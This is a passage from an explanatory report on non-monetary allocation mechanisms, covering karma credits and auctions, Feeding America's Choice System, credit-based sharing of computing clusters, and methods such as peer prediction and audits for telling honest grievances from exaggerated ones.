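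When everyone has an equal share, raising these prices by about 2% makes the same strategy an approximate equilibrium. The guarantee falls to about 61%, but people get at least 63% if everyone follows the strategy. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) had already achieved at least 63% in equilibrium, but with a guarantee of only 50%. Some resources, such as telescopes, may be useful only if kept for several rounds. For these, *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) proves a guarantee of almost 50%.

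The newest result goes back to the simple first-price auction. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, lets a person's strategy depend on how many credits and rounds are left. This guarantees the *fair floor*, the same kind of minimum as in the earlier mechanism by Csóka, but people no longer have to report how their urgency varies. With *n* equal participants, the fair floor is

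(1/*n*) × the average of the highest of *n* urgencies,

where all *n* urgencies follow that person's own pattern. For example, suppose there are five people and Dana's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of five such numbers averages 5/6, so Dana's floor is 1/6, or about 0.167 points per round. Drawing a winner at random would give Dana 0.1. Dana's ideal utility is 0.18, and 62.5% of that is about 0.113.

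The fair floor is lowest relative to ideal utility in the example where rounds are either urgent or worthless. For five people, it is then 67% of ideal utility, the same as the planner's limit. So given enough rounds, no system can guarantee people with equal shares a larger fraction of ideal utility than the simple auction does.

An equilibrium gives everyone at least the fair floor, so the factor of 1.283 from Csóka's earlier work also limits the auction's *price of anarchy*, which compares equilibrium results with the best possible ones. Over many rounds, no way of assigning the resource could give everybody more than 1.283 times what they get in equilibrium. This doesn't bound the group's total benefit, because the comparison doesn't assume that a point is worth the same to different people.

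| System | Guaranteed whatever the others do | In equilibrium | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, fixed bids | 50% | at least 50% | Ideal utility |
| First-price auction, random bids | 59% | at least 59% | Ideal utility |
| Requests with competitive subsidies | 62.5% | at least 62.5% | Ideal utility |
| The same with slightly higher prices | 61% | at least 63% | Ideal utility |
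| First-price auction, bids that adapt to the remaining budget | 100% | at least 100% | Fair floor |

These figures all describe the long run, which may be longer than a small group has. In the example from Csóka's earlier paper, the first person's guarantee takes about 245 rounds to rise above zero. With the constants in the new proof, it takes about 920, so a group that meets weekly can't rely on the theorem alone. The new mechanism's shortfall does eventually become smaller than the earlier one's, and actual results may be much better than the proof guarantees.

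### Objections and remedies

Equal credits can be unfair when people have unequal needs. In one computation from the 2022 karma paper, most people had urgent needs 10% of the time, while a tenth of the population had them 50% of the time. The group with more frequent urgent needs won only 44% of its contests, compared with 51% for everyone else. If a planner had always chosen the more urgent person, that group would have won 68%.

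Elokda and colleagues see this as a feature, since nobody can get more by faking frequent emergencies. But it is hard on someone with a chronic illness whose frequent emergencies are real. A group can give such a person a larger share of the redistributed karma, as a city might favour emergency care workers when it allocates fast lanes. But people then have a reason to exaggerate their needs, as they do with larger quotas.

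Hoarding is easier to correct. In another computation, half the population was patient and half was not. The patient half bid slightly less, accumulated more karma and won more often, although the gap was fairly small. A tax of 0.005*k*² on a balance of *k*, with the proceeds shared equally, closed the gap. Someone with 10 units is taxed 0.5 units, and someone with 40 is taxed 8. The tax applies equally to people who hoard and people saving for an emergency they can foresee.

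Participants might also collude. Dana and Eli could agree never to bid against each other, which would leave them more credits for outbidding Farah. The robust guarantees still hold in a first-price auction, because a group of opponents can do no more harm than a single opponent who holds all their credits. Farah would still get the guaranteed minimum, but the colluders may take everything above it. The karma equilibria offer less protection because they depend on people acting alone.

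Extra accounts are a more basic threat, because every guarantee depends on a person's share of the credits. If a winner pays 12 credits and they are split equally among three accounts, each receives 4. If Dana secretly opens a second account, each of the four accounts receives 3, so Dana gets 6. If the new account also comes with a starting budget, each honest participant's share of the credits falls from a third to a quarter. A group of five friends can limit each person to one account, but a public service would need to verify people's identities.

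Bidding with credits is harder for inexperienced bidders than bidding with money, because they also have to work out what a credit is worth. Berriaud and colleagues propose *adaptive karma pacing*, an automatic strategy that learns the value of karma from what a person spends and gains. If the competing bids follow a stable pattern, the strategy does as well in the long run as any other. If everyone uses it, their bidding is expected to settle down. It is also an approximate equilibrium, but only in a large population where the same two people rarely compete, so the equilibrium result doesn't cover small groups.

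Software could do the bidding, as the 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues suggests, but it would still need information about how urgent each round is for its user. A request-based system is simpler for people to use themselves, since they only have to recognise their most important rounds.

### When everyone shares the result

Like the results on promised utility, all these models assume that only the winner benefits, so anyone who hides their interest in a workshop slot risks losing it. But a choice of restaurant can benefit several people. Suppose Dana and Eli both want Indian food, which is worth 10 points to each of them, while Farah wants French food and bids 4. If Dana bids 6, the group eats Indian food. Dana pays 6 and gets 2 back, while Eli gets the same dinner, pays nothing and receives 2. Eli therefore does best by leaving the bidding to Dana, and Dana has the same reason to leave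 it to Eli. If both hold back, the group eats French food even though two of the three wanted Indian.

Credits for shared decisions can therefore encourage people to understate what they want. If the assistant added up the bids for each restaurant, Dana and Eli could both contribute credits, but each would still prefer the other to contribute more. The assistant could instead deduct credits from everyone who approves of the winning restaurant, but people could then keep their credits by hiding their approval, as one voter did under the Method of Equal Shares.

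A group could also auction the right to choose the restaurant, which only one person can hold at a time. This works better when everyone's tastes are different. If Dana and Eli like the same food, each benefits when the other wins, so each has a reason to let the other pay.

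## What happened when credits were tried on people and institutions?

In the computations by Elokda and colleagues, karma did nearly as well as a planner who knows everyone's urgency, as long as people cared about the future and bid sensibly. In the first controlled experiment on karma, real people bid less well and achieved about a fifth or less of the available improvement. Credits have a better record at an American food charity, which has used them since 2005. Computer scientists have also designed systems that let users of shared machines earn priority by lending.

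### Bidding karma against strangers

Elokda and colleagues recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of 20 that each played 50 rounds. Everyone started with 9 units of karma and could hold at most 18. In every round, the software paired people at random and told each person their own urgency, but not their opponent's. Both then bid in secret under the usual karma rules, and the winner scored points equal to their urgency. People who scored more points earned more money.

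The experiment compared two patterns of urgency. In one, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal odds. In the other, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The experiment also varied the bidding rules. Some groups could bid any whole number up to their karma balance, while others could bid only nothing or half of it.

The table shows how many more points the groups scored than expected from coin tosses. The last column is the expected gain if the more urgent person had always won.

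| Urgency | Permitted bids | Average gain | Range across five groups | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% | 33% |
| 1 or 5 | Any | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% | 33% |
| 1 or 9 | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% | 50% |
| 1 or 9 | Any | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups gained something, but the averages were only 15% to 21% of the possible gain. Part of the shortfall came from 23 people who dropped out, after which the software bid zero for them. Excluding their scores raises the average gains to between about 10% and 15%, but this overstates how well karma worked, because the remaining players easily won against anyone who had dropped out.

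Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better than under random allocation. They ranked participants by their results and compared each tenth with the same tenth under simulated coin tosses, because coin tosses also leave some people unlucky. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% beat the score they could personally have expected from coin tosses. The table shows the three lowest tenths, measured against each person's own expected score.

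| Participants | Median result with karma | Average result with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −52% | −34% |
| Second-lowest tenth | −13% | −20% |
| Third-lowest tenth | −2% | −13% |

Every tenth of participants above the lowest did better with karma than with coin tosses. Dropouts made up much of the lowest tenth, and the rest of that tenth did about as well as with coin tosses. So karma reduced bad luck for most people who kept playing, but didn't eliminate it.

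### Exaggerating at one's own expense

The main mistake was to bid too much when urgency was low. The median bid was 3 in rounds with low urgency and 4 in rounds with high urgency, whereas in equilibrium the gap is wide enough for an urgent person to win nearly every time against someone who isn't. The lowest-scoring tenth bid about the same amount either way. (A logging fault lost some of the losing bids, so the true averages may be slightly lower.)

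People bid high in rounds that hardly mattered to them, even though this used up credits. Such a bid is the closest thing karma has to a false claim of urgency. The likely reasons are impatience and confusion, since a high bid can win whether or not anyone believes the round is urgent for the bidder. In low-urgency rounds, the average bids matched those of someone who values the next round only 60% as much as the current one. In urgent rounds, the same people bid as if they were much more patient.

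It isn't clear how much overbidding hurt the people who did it. Several of the highest scorers also bid too much in rounds with low urgency, while most people who scored below expectations had bid too little in urgent rounds. But overbidding can directly harm an opponent, because someone may win a round worth 1 point to them when it was worth 9 to the person they beat. Requiring people to bid credits for priority therefore doesn't prevent all the harm that exaggeration can do.

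Practice didn't noticeably help, as the median gain was 11% in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. Training may help more, because when Elokda and colleagues ran one version with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, the median gain was 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants. Most groups of friends won't have that training, but a simpler way of bidding may work just as well for them. People who could bid only nothing or half their karma did about as well as those who could bid any amount, at least when urgency had only two levels. Elokda and colleagues suggest a future experiment in which people decide whether to bid and software chooses the amount.

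The researchers also simulated some alternatives. Giving priority to whoever had won less often was no more efficient than tossing coins, because that rule doesn't account for urgency. A quota that allowed about half or double the right number of strong claims achieved roughly half the possible gain, which is more than real people achieved with karma. This comparison favors the quota, because the simulated people used theirs as honestly as they could. Still, real people in Engelmann and Grimm's experiment achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain with an exactly fitted quota. The two experiments recruited different people, but a group that can estimate how often its members have urgent needs may do better with a quota than with karma.

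### The queue for food

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the charity replaced a queue with a credit system called the Choice System. Prendergast, an economist, helped design the system, so the evaluations below partly come from someone with a stake in it.

A food bank's place in the old queue depended on how much food it had already been offered relative to its Goal Factor, a measure of local poverty. When a truckload arrived, Feeding America called the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept. Refusing a load moved a food bank back in the queue as much as accepting it did, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared.

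The queue worked much like a satisfaction record, and complaints couldn't distort it because it counted pounds of food. It also did what its designers wanted, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more food.

A pound of food could be worth a lot to one food bank and nothing to another. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received and knew little about the rest. Some food banks had generous local donors and others had almost none, and their stocks changed from week to week. In one case the designers often discussed, Feeding America offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

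Feeding America could have asked every food bank what it had in stock, but the answers might not have been honest. An early draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) models a charity that sends ordinary food to whoever has the least of it. Well-supplied food banks then gain by claiming to be poor. To keep them honest, the charity has to give them more of the scarce foods that every food bank can always use, such as cereal. In the model, credits can do this without anyone reporting their stocks. Each food bank gets the same budget per client, and the well-supplied ones choose to spend theirs on cereal. The result assumes that no food bank is big enough to influence prices through its own bids.

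### Bidding with shares

The credits are called *shares*, and they work like this:

1. Feeding America gives each food bank a starting budget in proportion to its Goal Factor. Food banks can save shares but can't exchange them for money.
2. Food banks bid in secret on the available truckloads, about 50 a day, in auctions that close at noon and 4 pm. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.
3. At midnight, the system returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to their Goal Factors.

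Feeding America's share system is a form of karma, except that it redistributes shares according to measured need instead of equally. If the supply of food grows, Feeding America issues more shares to keep prices steady. A food bank that has saved 200,000 shares receives no more until it spends some.

Many food bank directors feared that a market would favour large organisations, so the designers added several protections. Bids were secret, with at least two hours' notice, so a small food bank didn't need someone watching the website until the last minute. The table lists other measures and how much food banks used them up to 2011.

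| Protection | Use |
|---|---|
| Interest-free credit for food banks with below-median Goal Factors | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 |
| Joint bids by food banks that can't use a whole truckload | 1.2% to 2% of winning bids |
| Letting Feeding America's staff bid on a food bank's behalf | Only when a director was on holiday |
| A committee that could grant extra shares for unusual hardship | Never met |

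Food banks that borrow must put at least half of their nightly shares towards the debt until they repay it. They can also make negative bids, receiving up to 2,000 shares for taking a load that nobody wants.

The committee could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50% for as long as three years, which gave food banks an obvious reason to exaggerate. No food bank ever applied for an increase. Prendergast takes this as a sign of satisfaction, but it also means that nobody has tested whether the committee could recognise an exaggerated appeal. The directors also refused to let past purchases affect future budgets, so a food bank couldn't earn more shares by shopping as though it were poor.

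The system was still running in late 2025. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula, which sold for 40,000. The winner, a New York food bank, spent more shares on formula that day than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

### How much was due to bidding?

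The auction prices soon showed that counting pounds had been misleading. From 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Some food banks bought small amounts of expensive food and left part of their budget unspent. Those that concentrated on cheaper food received 66% more of it than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive kinds.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), the final version of the study, reports that small food banks obtained 72% more food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional quality. It estimates that redistributing the same food raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million.

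Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds of food a year, but the cause is less clear. The queue had handled 200 to 220 million pounds a year. In its first seven months, the new system handled 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million in a normal seven months. The timing suggests that the Choice System helped, perhaps because Feeding America could accept more donations once it could place them quickly. However, the charity also revised its measure of need and let more organisations into the system around the same time. Prendergast adds that some of the extra food would probably have reached people in need by another route.

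A separate analysis avoids this problem by holding the food supply fixed. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulated both systems. The Choice System was worth as much as an extra 105 tons of food a day, or about a third of the daily supply. Adding its features one at a time divides up the benefit as follows:

| Change from the old queue | Benefit in tons a day | Share of the total |
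|---|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank instead of about ten | 17 | 16% |
| Let food banks bid for each load | 38 | 36% |
| Auction the day's loads together instead of one by one | 50 | 48% |

Bidding accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 4 to 66 tons for bidding and 16 to 83 tons for auctioning loads together. The split might also change if the features were added in another order, but Altmann couldn't simulate grouped loads without bids. The total also depends on the model, since an earlier version of Altmann's paper put the benefit at 17.1% instead of 32.7%.

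The simulations also suggest why grouping matters. Under the queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept a load, because they didn't know when they would next be offered one. They took food that other food banks needed more. This resembles exaggerated need, but it came from uncertainty, not an attempt to deceive. Showing people several options at once may reduce it without requiring them to be more honest.

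### Earning priority by lending

In the food auctions, participants reveal their needs by spending credits. Organisations that share computers can instead let people earn priority by lending machines they don't need. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) compare several such systems. Two come from *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, a 2018 paper they wrote with colleagues. A third, published by Vuppalapati and colleagues in 2023, is also called Karma but has no bidding. Users only say how many machines they need, and the system calculates who has priority.

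Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah each contribute one machine to a shared pool. Dana and Eli want two machines in every round. Farah wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third. The simplest system, *static sharing*, treats each round separately and divides the machines equally among those who need them. Dana and Eli therefore share Farah's machine in the first two rounds, but Farah gets only one machine in the third.

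*Dynamic sharing* keeps a running total of what everyone has received and gives priority to whoever has received least, relative to what they contributed. Farah then gets all three machines in the last round. The cluster version of Karma lies between these two. It guarantees each user a fraction α of their own machines whenever they want them, and distributes the rest by running total. Users gain credits when others borrow what they donate and lose credits when they borrow. In the example, the totals work out as follows:

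| System | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static sharing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Karma with α = 1/2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Dynamic sharing (the same as Karma with α = 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Static sharing is strategyproof, but it never compensates Farah. Dynamic sharing does, but like many of the voting rules it is only online strategyproof, so a lie now can still benefit the liar later. Karma isn't fully strategyproof either, and it is an open question whether it is even online strategyproof when α is above zero.

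Users here are more tempted to understate their demand than to inflate it, because a user who asks for too many machines receives some they can't use, and these count as borrowed. Zahedi and Freeman show that users can gain by understating demand in systems that let lenders reclaim what they lent before others borrow more. In their example, three users own one machine each, and user 1 can gain by hiding a real need in the first round.

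| Round | Machines user 1 needs | Received if honest | Received after claiming to need none in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **4.5** |

User 1 gives up one machine and later gets an extra one and a half. The net gain of half a machine comes from user 3, whose total falls from 6 to 5.5. This is like free-riding, except that the liar goes without something in the first round and needs to predict later demand to benefit.

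The example proves that no system can be strategyproof, treat all users alike, leave no useful machine idle and repay lenders in this way. Giving everyone their own machine in every round is strategyproof and creates no debts, but it wastes machines whenever their owners don't need them. The 2018 paper also shows that when extra machines are worth a little to people who already have enough, a system that decides round by round and avoids waste can't be strategyproof. It also can't guarantee that people do at least as well as they would by keeping their own machines.

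Zahedi and Freeman's own system, LendRecoup, gives one credit for each machine lent and takes one for each machine borrowed. They compared it with the others in simulations of 50 users over 500 rounds, using records of demand from a Google computing cluster. The last column compares the least-served user with a typical one, adjusting for how much each contributed. A score of 1 would mean they did equally well.

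| System | Users who did worse than with only their own machines | Least-served user compared with a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| Static sharing | 0% | 0.08 |
| Dynamic sharing | 35.8% | 0.42 |
| Karma with α = 1/2 | 36.5% | 0.41 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 0.26 |

All four systems used the same total capacity. Dynamic sharing and Karma spread it more evenly, but over a third of users would have been slightly better off alone. The worst-affected user lost about 4%. These results don't measure resistance to lying, because the simulations treat every request as honest. The Google data also record requests rather than needs, and cluster users are known to pad their requests.

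### Using credits in a group's assistant

An AI assistant could borrow the idea of rewarding sacrifices it can observe. If Dana gives up a workshop slot and Eli uses it, the assistant can credit Dana without asking how either of them feels. Dana may not have wanted the slot, but Eli still benefited. The assistant can't check a complaint about last week's dinner in the same way. It could also offer several weeks of slots at once, so that people can see what is coming and don't grab the first one available.

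Feeding America gives bigger budgets to areas with greater need. It measures need mainly from poverty and population figures, which a food bank can't change by complaining. This approach is harder to copy where such figures don't exist. A city service might have similar statistics, but a group of friends would usually have to rely on what its members say about themselves.

Food banks can also bid far more often than a group of friends would. Prendergast attributes much of the Choice System's success to a constant flow of food and to participants who expect to stay indefinitely. A food bank that loses one auction can bid again the same day. Five friends who choose a restaurant once a week would need almost a year to play as many rounds as the online participants did in one session, and those participants still hadn't learned to bid well.

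None of these three cases involved a result that everyone shares. The evidence therefore applies to an assistant that allocates meeting slots or computing time, but is of little use for judging one that picks a restaurant for a group.

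## Can a system tell a true grievance from an inflated one?

Quotas and credits make people give something up to get priority, so the system doesn't have to work out who is telling the truth. Other methods check people's reports against what they do, what happens later or what others say. This can work for claims that leave evidence, but how much someone disliked a dinner rarely leaves any. A system that guesses anyway will sometimes reject honest complaints.

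### Learning from what people do for themselves

An *assistance game* models an AI system that helps a person without knowing at first what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different aims. People first do some work for their own benefit while the system watches. The system then acts to maximize the group's total benefit.

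People who care only about what the system does afterwards can mislead it through their behaviour. Someone who wants a spicier shared meal can cook food even spicier than they like, just as people can exaggerate their ideal spice level when a system averages their reports. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for one widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading behaviour.

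Their remedy is to make people's own work matter more to them. A person's total benefit is then

β × (benefit from their own work) + (benefit from what the system does),

where β is the relative importance of their own work. Suppose each part consists of a single choice, and every option is worth a whole number of points up to *M*. If β is greater than *M*, people do best by choosing an option they like most, whatever the others do and whatever rule the system uses. A false choice gives up at least 1 point, which counts β times, and the system can't give back more than *M*.

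For example, suppose Dana, Eli and Farah each pick one cuisine for their own lunches over the next few days. The assistant then books one shared dinner in the most popular cuisine, and a three-way tie goes to French. Thai food is worth 3 points to Dana, Indian 2 and French 0. Eli has picked Indian and Farah has picked French. If Dana honestly picks Thai, the tie leads to a French dinner, but if Dana pretends to prefer Indian, the group eats Indian food.

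| Days of lunches (β) | Dana's points if honest | Dana's points if lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |

In this case, lying stops being worthwhile after two days. With four or more days, no lie could be worthwhile under any rule, because the liar would lose at least 4 points and the best possible dinner is worth only 3.

In an earlier paper of the same name, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), people make a new choice each time. Dana could then never benefit from telling more than three lies, however many lunches there are. If the assistant goes by each person's most frequent choice, Dana would have to lie at about half the lunches to change it, so seven lunches are enough to make honesty the best strategy.

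A smaller share of benefit from people's own choices still reduces the incentive to lie. The later paper considers three people who choose among three options by majority, with ties broken at random. If their own choices have no direct consequences, a third of all possible preferences give a person a reason to lie in some situation. That falls to a ninth when those choices matter as much as the system's.

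However, the full guarantee rules out most situations in which people would want much help. Dana's own lunches have to be worth several times as much as the dinner the assistant books. In a simulation with two people in a small grid world, the strategic one had reason to be honest once β exceeded 100. The requirement also grows when the system keeps using what it has learned. If one false choice could influence ten dinners, Dana might gain up to 30 points from it, so the lunches would have to continue for more than 30 days.

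Watching people's choices reveals what they like most, but not how strongly they feel. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, yet neither would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues let each person benefit from an option only the first time they choose it, so people choose their favorite first, then their next favorite, and so on. This reveals their full rankings, but not how much more they like one option than another.

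An assistant might reasonably doubt someone who calls Indian food inedible and orders it for lunch every day. But if Dana really prefers Thai food, Dana's lunch orders don't show whether Dana found last Tuesday's French dinner miserable or merely dull.

### Scoring people on their record

A system can also trust people more if their earlier reports turned out to be accurate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme of this kind for labelers who give feedback repeatedly, perhaps every week:

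1. Each labeler compares pairs of answers and reports the probability that the first one is better.
2. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it. All labelers start with a weight of 1.
3. Customers use the model, and the system observes which answer they prefer. The result *p* is 1 if they prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise.
4. The system multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α × (report − *p*)², using the average squared error over that round's comparisons. The number α sets how harshly it treats mistakes.

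Suppose a labeler believes that the first answer has a 70% chance of being better. Reporting 70% gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. An honest labeler's weight then shrinks to about 8% of its starting value, and the exaggerator's to under 3%. Influence depends only on the ratio between the weights, so the honest labeler ends up with about three times as much.

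Hao and Duan measure the scheme's *regret*, which is its total squared error minus that of the best single labeler. With *N* labelers and *T* rounds, the regret is at most 3√(*T* ln *N*/2). The average regret per round therefore approaches zero, but it may never shrink if the system weights everyone equally. For five labelers, the bound after 100 rounds is 0.27 per round, which is no help because always answering 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.027.

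The proof of honesty assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible over the whole period. A labeler who cares about this week's result might accept less weight later to get their way now, and in the last round nobody has a reason to protect their weight. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so they don't show how real labelers would respond.

The scheme has a more basic problem with grievances, because it needs an event that settles who was right. Customers' choices can settle a prediction about customers, but nothing that happens after Tuesday's dinner reveals how much Dana minded it.

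Using the group's opinion as the truth instead would penalize the people a satisfaction record is supposed to help. Suppose the assistant scores each of the three French-lovers and two Indian-lovers against the taste of a randomly chosen friend, who prefers French food 60% of the time. A French-lover who reports a 90% taste for French food has an average error of 0.33, while an Indian-lover who reports 10% has an average error of 0.49. With the same α, the French-lover would have more than seven times as much influence as the Indian-lover after 100 rounds, although both were honest. The Indian-lover could avoid losing influence by predicting the group's taste, but then the assistant would learn nothing about their own.

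### Comparing people with one another

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when there is no objective answer to check them against. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that these methods use the correlation between what different people observe. In the simplest version, two people get a payment if their reports match. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a person believes there is a 70% chance that a peer has observed the same thing they did. If the peer is honest, reporting the truth earns the payment 70% of the time and lying earns it 30% of the time.

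This depends on how people's experiences are related. Suppose Dana disliked a dinner and gets 1 point for giving the same report as Eli, who is honest:

| How their experiences are related | Chance that Eli disliked it too | Dana's expected payment if honest | Dana's expected payment for claiming to like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, because the kitchen had a bad night | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
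| Opposite, because Eli loves French food | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the payment discourages a true complaint. This can also happen when interests are not opposed. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who thinks a submission is weak but expects the other reviewers to accept nearly everything. If the reward depends only on agreement, the reviewer may do best by accepting the submission too.

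More elaborate methods avoid some of these problems. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses three people who each compare a different pair of options. Suppose Dana says that French food is better than Indian. Dana gets a bonus if Eli, who compares Thai with Indian, prefers Thai, and pays a penalty if Farah, who compares Thai with French, prefers Thai. If Dana really thinks French is better, that is some evidence that others rate French highly and Indian poorly. Thai is then more likely to beat Indian than to beat French, so Dana can expect to gain by answering honestly.

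Under the 2026 paper's method, people submit whole rankings and are paid for each pair of items that they and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If the paper's assumptions hold, honesty gives a person at least as good a chance as any lie of reaching any given payment, so it also suits people who dislike risk. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) had found that no existing method naturally met this standard without strong assumptions.

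Both of these methods assume that people make noisy judgements about one underlying order. The newer one allows for differences in accuracy, but not for opposite preferences. In the 2024 paper's tests on real sushi rankings, people still had a stronger incentive to be honest even though the data didn't fully fit the theory, which is encouraging for tastes that partly overlap. But an incentive that works for most of a population may still fail a person with unusual tastes, who often has the most to complain about.

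Another approach pays people for the *mutual information* between their reports, which measures how much one report helps to predict the other. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that this measure is zero when the reports are independent. If Eli's reports contain no information about Dana's experience, the payment gives Dana no reason to be honest. The chapter adds that these methods need either a lot of data or shared prior beliefs, and that simpler checks are often more practical.

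The incentives also depend on people caring only about the payment. Someone who wants to choose next week's restaurant would accept a small loss for that choice, so the payment has to be worth more than the priority a false complaint could win.

Manyika and colleagues, whose model also covers labelers' effort, want to rule out equilibria in which people answer without forming a judgement, and to make honesty worthwhile when others are honest. Their proposed method, Acyclic Peer Agreement, also relies on agreement between labelers, so it seems better suited to things everyone can observe, such as slow service, than to private feelings. They say only that they hope to prove its guarantees.

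### The cost of disbelieving honest people

An assistant could still try to spot exaggeration from a person's wording, how often they complain, or how far they disagree with others. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 80% of exaggerated complaints but also wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 complaints in this example.

| Share of complaints that are exaggerated | Exaggerated complaints flagged | Honest complaints flagged | Share of flagged complaints that are honest |
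|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |

Most flagged complaints are honest unless more than one complaint in nine is exaggerated. A designer who doesn't know how common exaggeration is can't tell which row applies. A more cautious detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more exaggerated complaints. If it flagged only 1% of honest complaints and 40% of exaggerated ones, the flagged complaints in the second row would include about 10 honest ones and 20 exaggerated ones, and the detector would miss another 30 exaggerated ones.

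How much harm this does depends on whose honest complaints are mistaken for exaggeration. Suppose the assistant that uses Dana's and Eli's tallies of losses to decide who wins the next round counts only a fraction *d* of Eli's losses, though both are honest. Dana's long-run share of wins, *p*, then satisfies *pd* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/(1 + *d*). If the assistant ignores half of Eli's complaints, Dana wins two-thirds of the rounds. Dana would win the same share by reporting a loss of 0.5 after every win to an assistant that believed everyone.

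If the assistant ignored half of each person's complaints, each would still win half the rounds in the long run. A detector that makes mistakes equally often for everyone may therefore do little lasting damage in a system like this, though it could still make someone wait longer for their turn. A detector that makes more mistakes about certain people can be as unfair as the exaggeration it is meant to prevent.

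An assistant that looks for exaggeration is likely to misjudge some people more often than others, because many signs of exaggeration are also signs of a real problem. A person with unusual tastes will disagree with the group more often, lose more often and have more to complain about. Someone with a chronic illness may report one urgent need after another. Exaggerators can learn to make their complaints look ordinary, but an honest person with an extreme complaint would have to understate it to do the same. People who expect the assistant to disbelieve them may also stop complaining, and they will then appear satisfied in the record.

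### Audits and appeals

A system can check a few reports properly instead of guessing about every one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider settings such as students grading each other's work, where a trusted evaluator (a teaching assistant) can check some of the grades. Their simple scheme sometimes bases a person's reward on agreement with the trusted evaluator and otherwise gives the reward automatically. It provides stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction methods and uses fewer checks.

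Random checks also avoid singling out people who seem suspicious. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies people who describe themselves to a system that gives a resource to everyone above a certain score. Auditing them with equal probability is optimal in this setting because anyone can make any claim without effort or expense.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) applies audits to repeated decisions without money. In each round, people report how much they value a resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest report wins. The system sometimes audits the winner afterwards. It can't take the resource back, but it permanently excludes anyone it catches exaggerating.

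The threat works as long as people have enough to lose. Suppose Dana expects to gain 0.2 points per round by staying in the system and can gain at most 1 point now by lying. With 100 rounds left, Dana would risk losing 20 points, so a 5% chance of an audit is enough to deter the lie. With 10 rounds left, the chance has to be 50%. With fewer than five left, even a certain audit may not be enough.

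The system doesn't know in advance how much each person stands to lose, so it estimates how often each would win if everyone were honest. It then asks all participants whether the estimates are biased. If one person's estimate is too high, the system will audit that person too rarely, and the others have a reason to object because they would lose rounds to that person's lies. If it is too low, the system will audit that person too often, and that person has a reason to object. If anyone objects, the system starts the estimate again.

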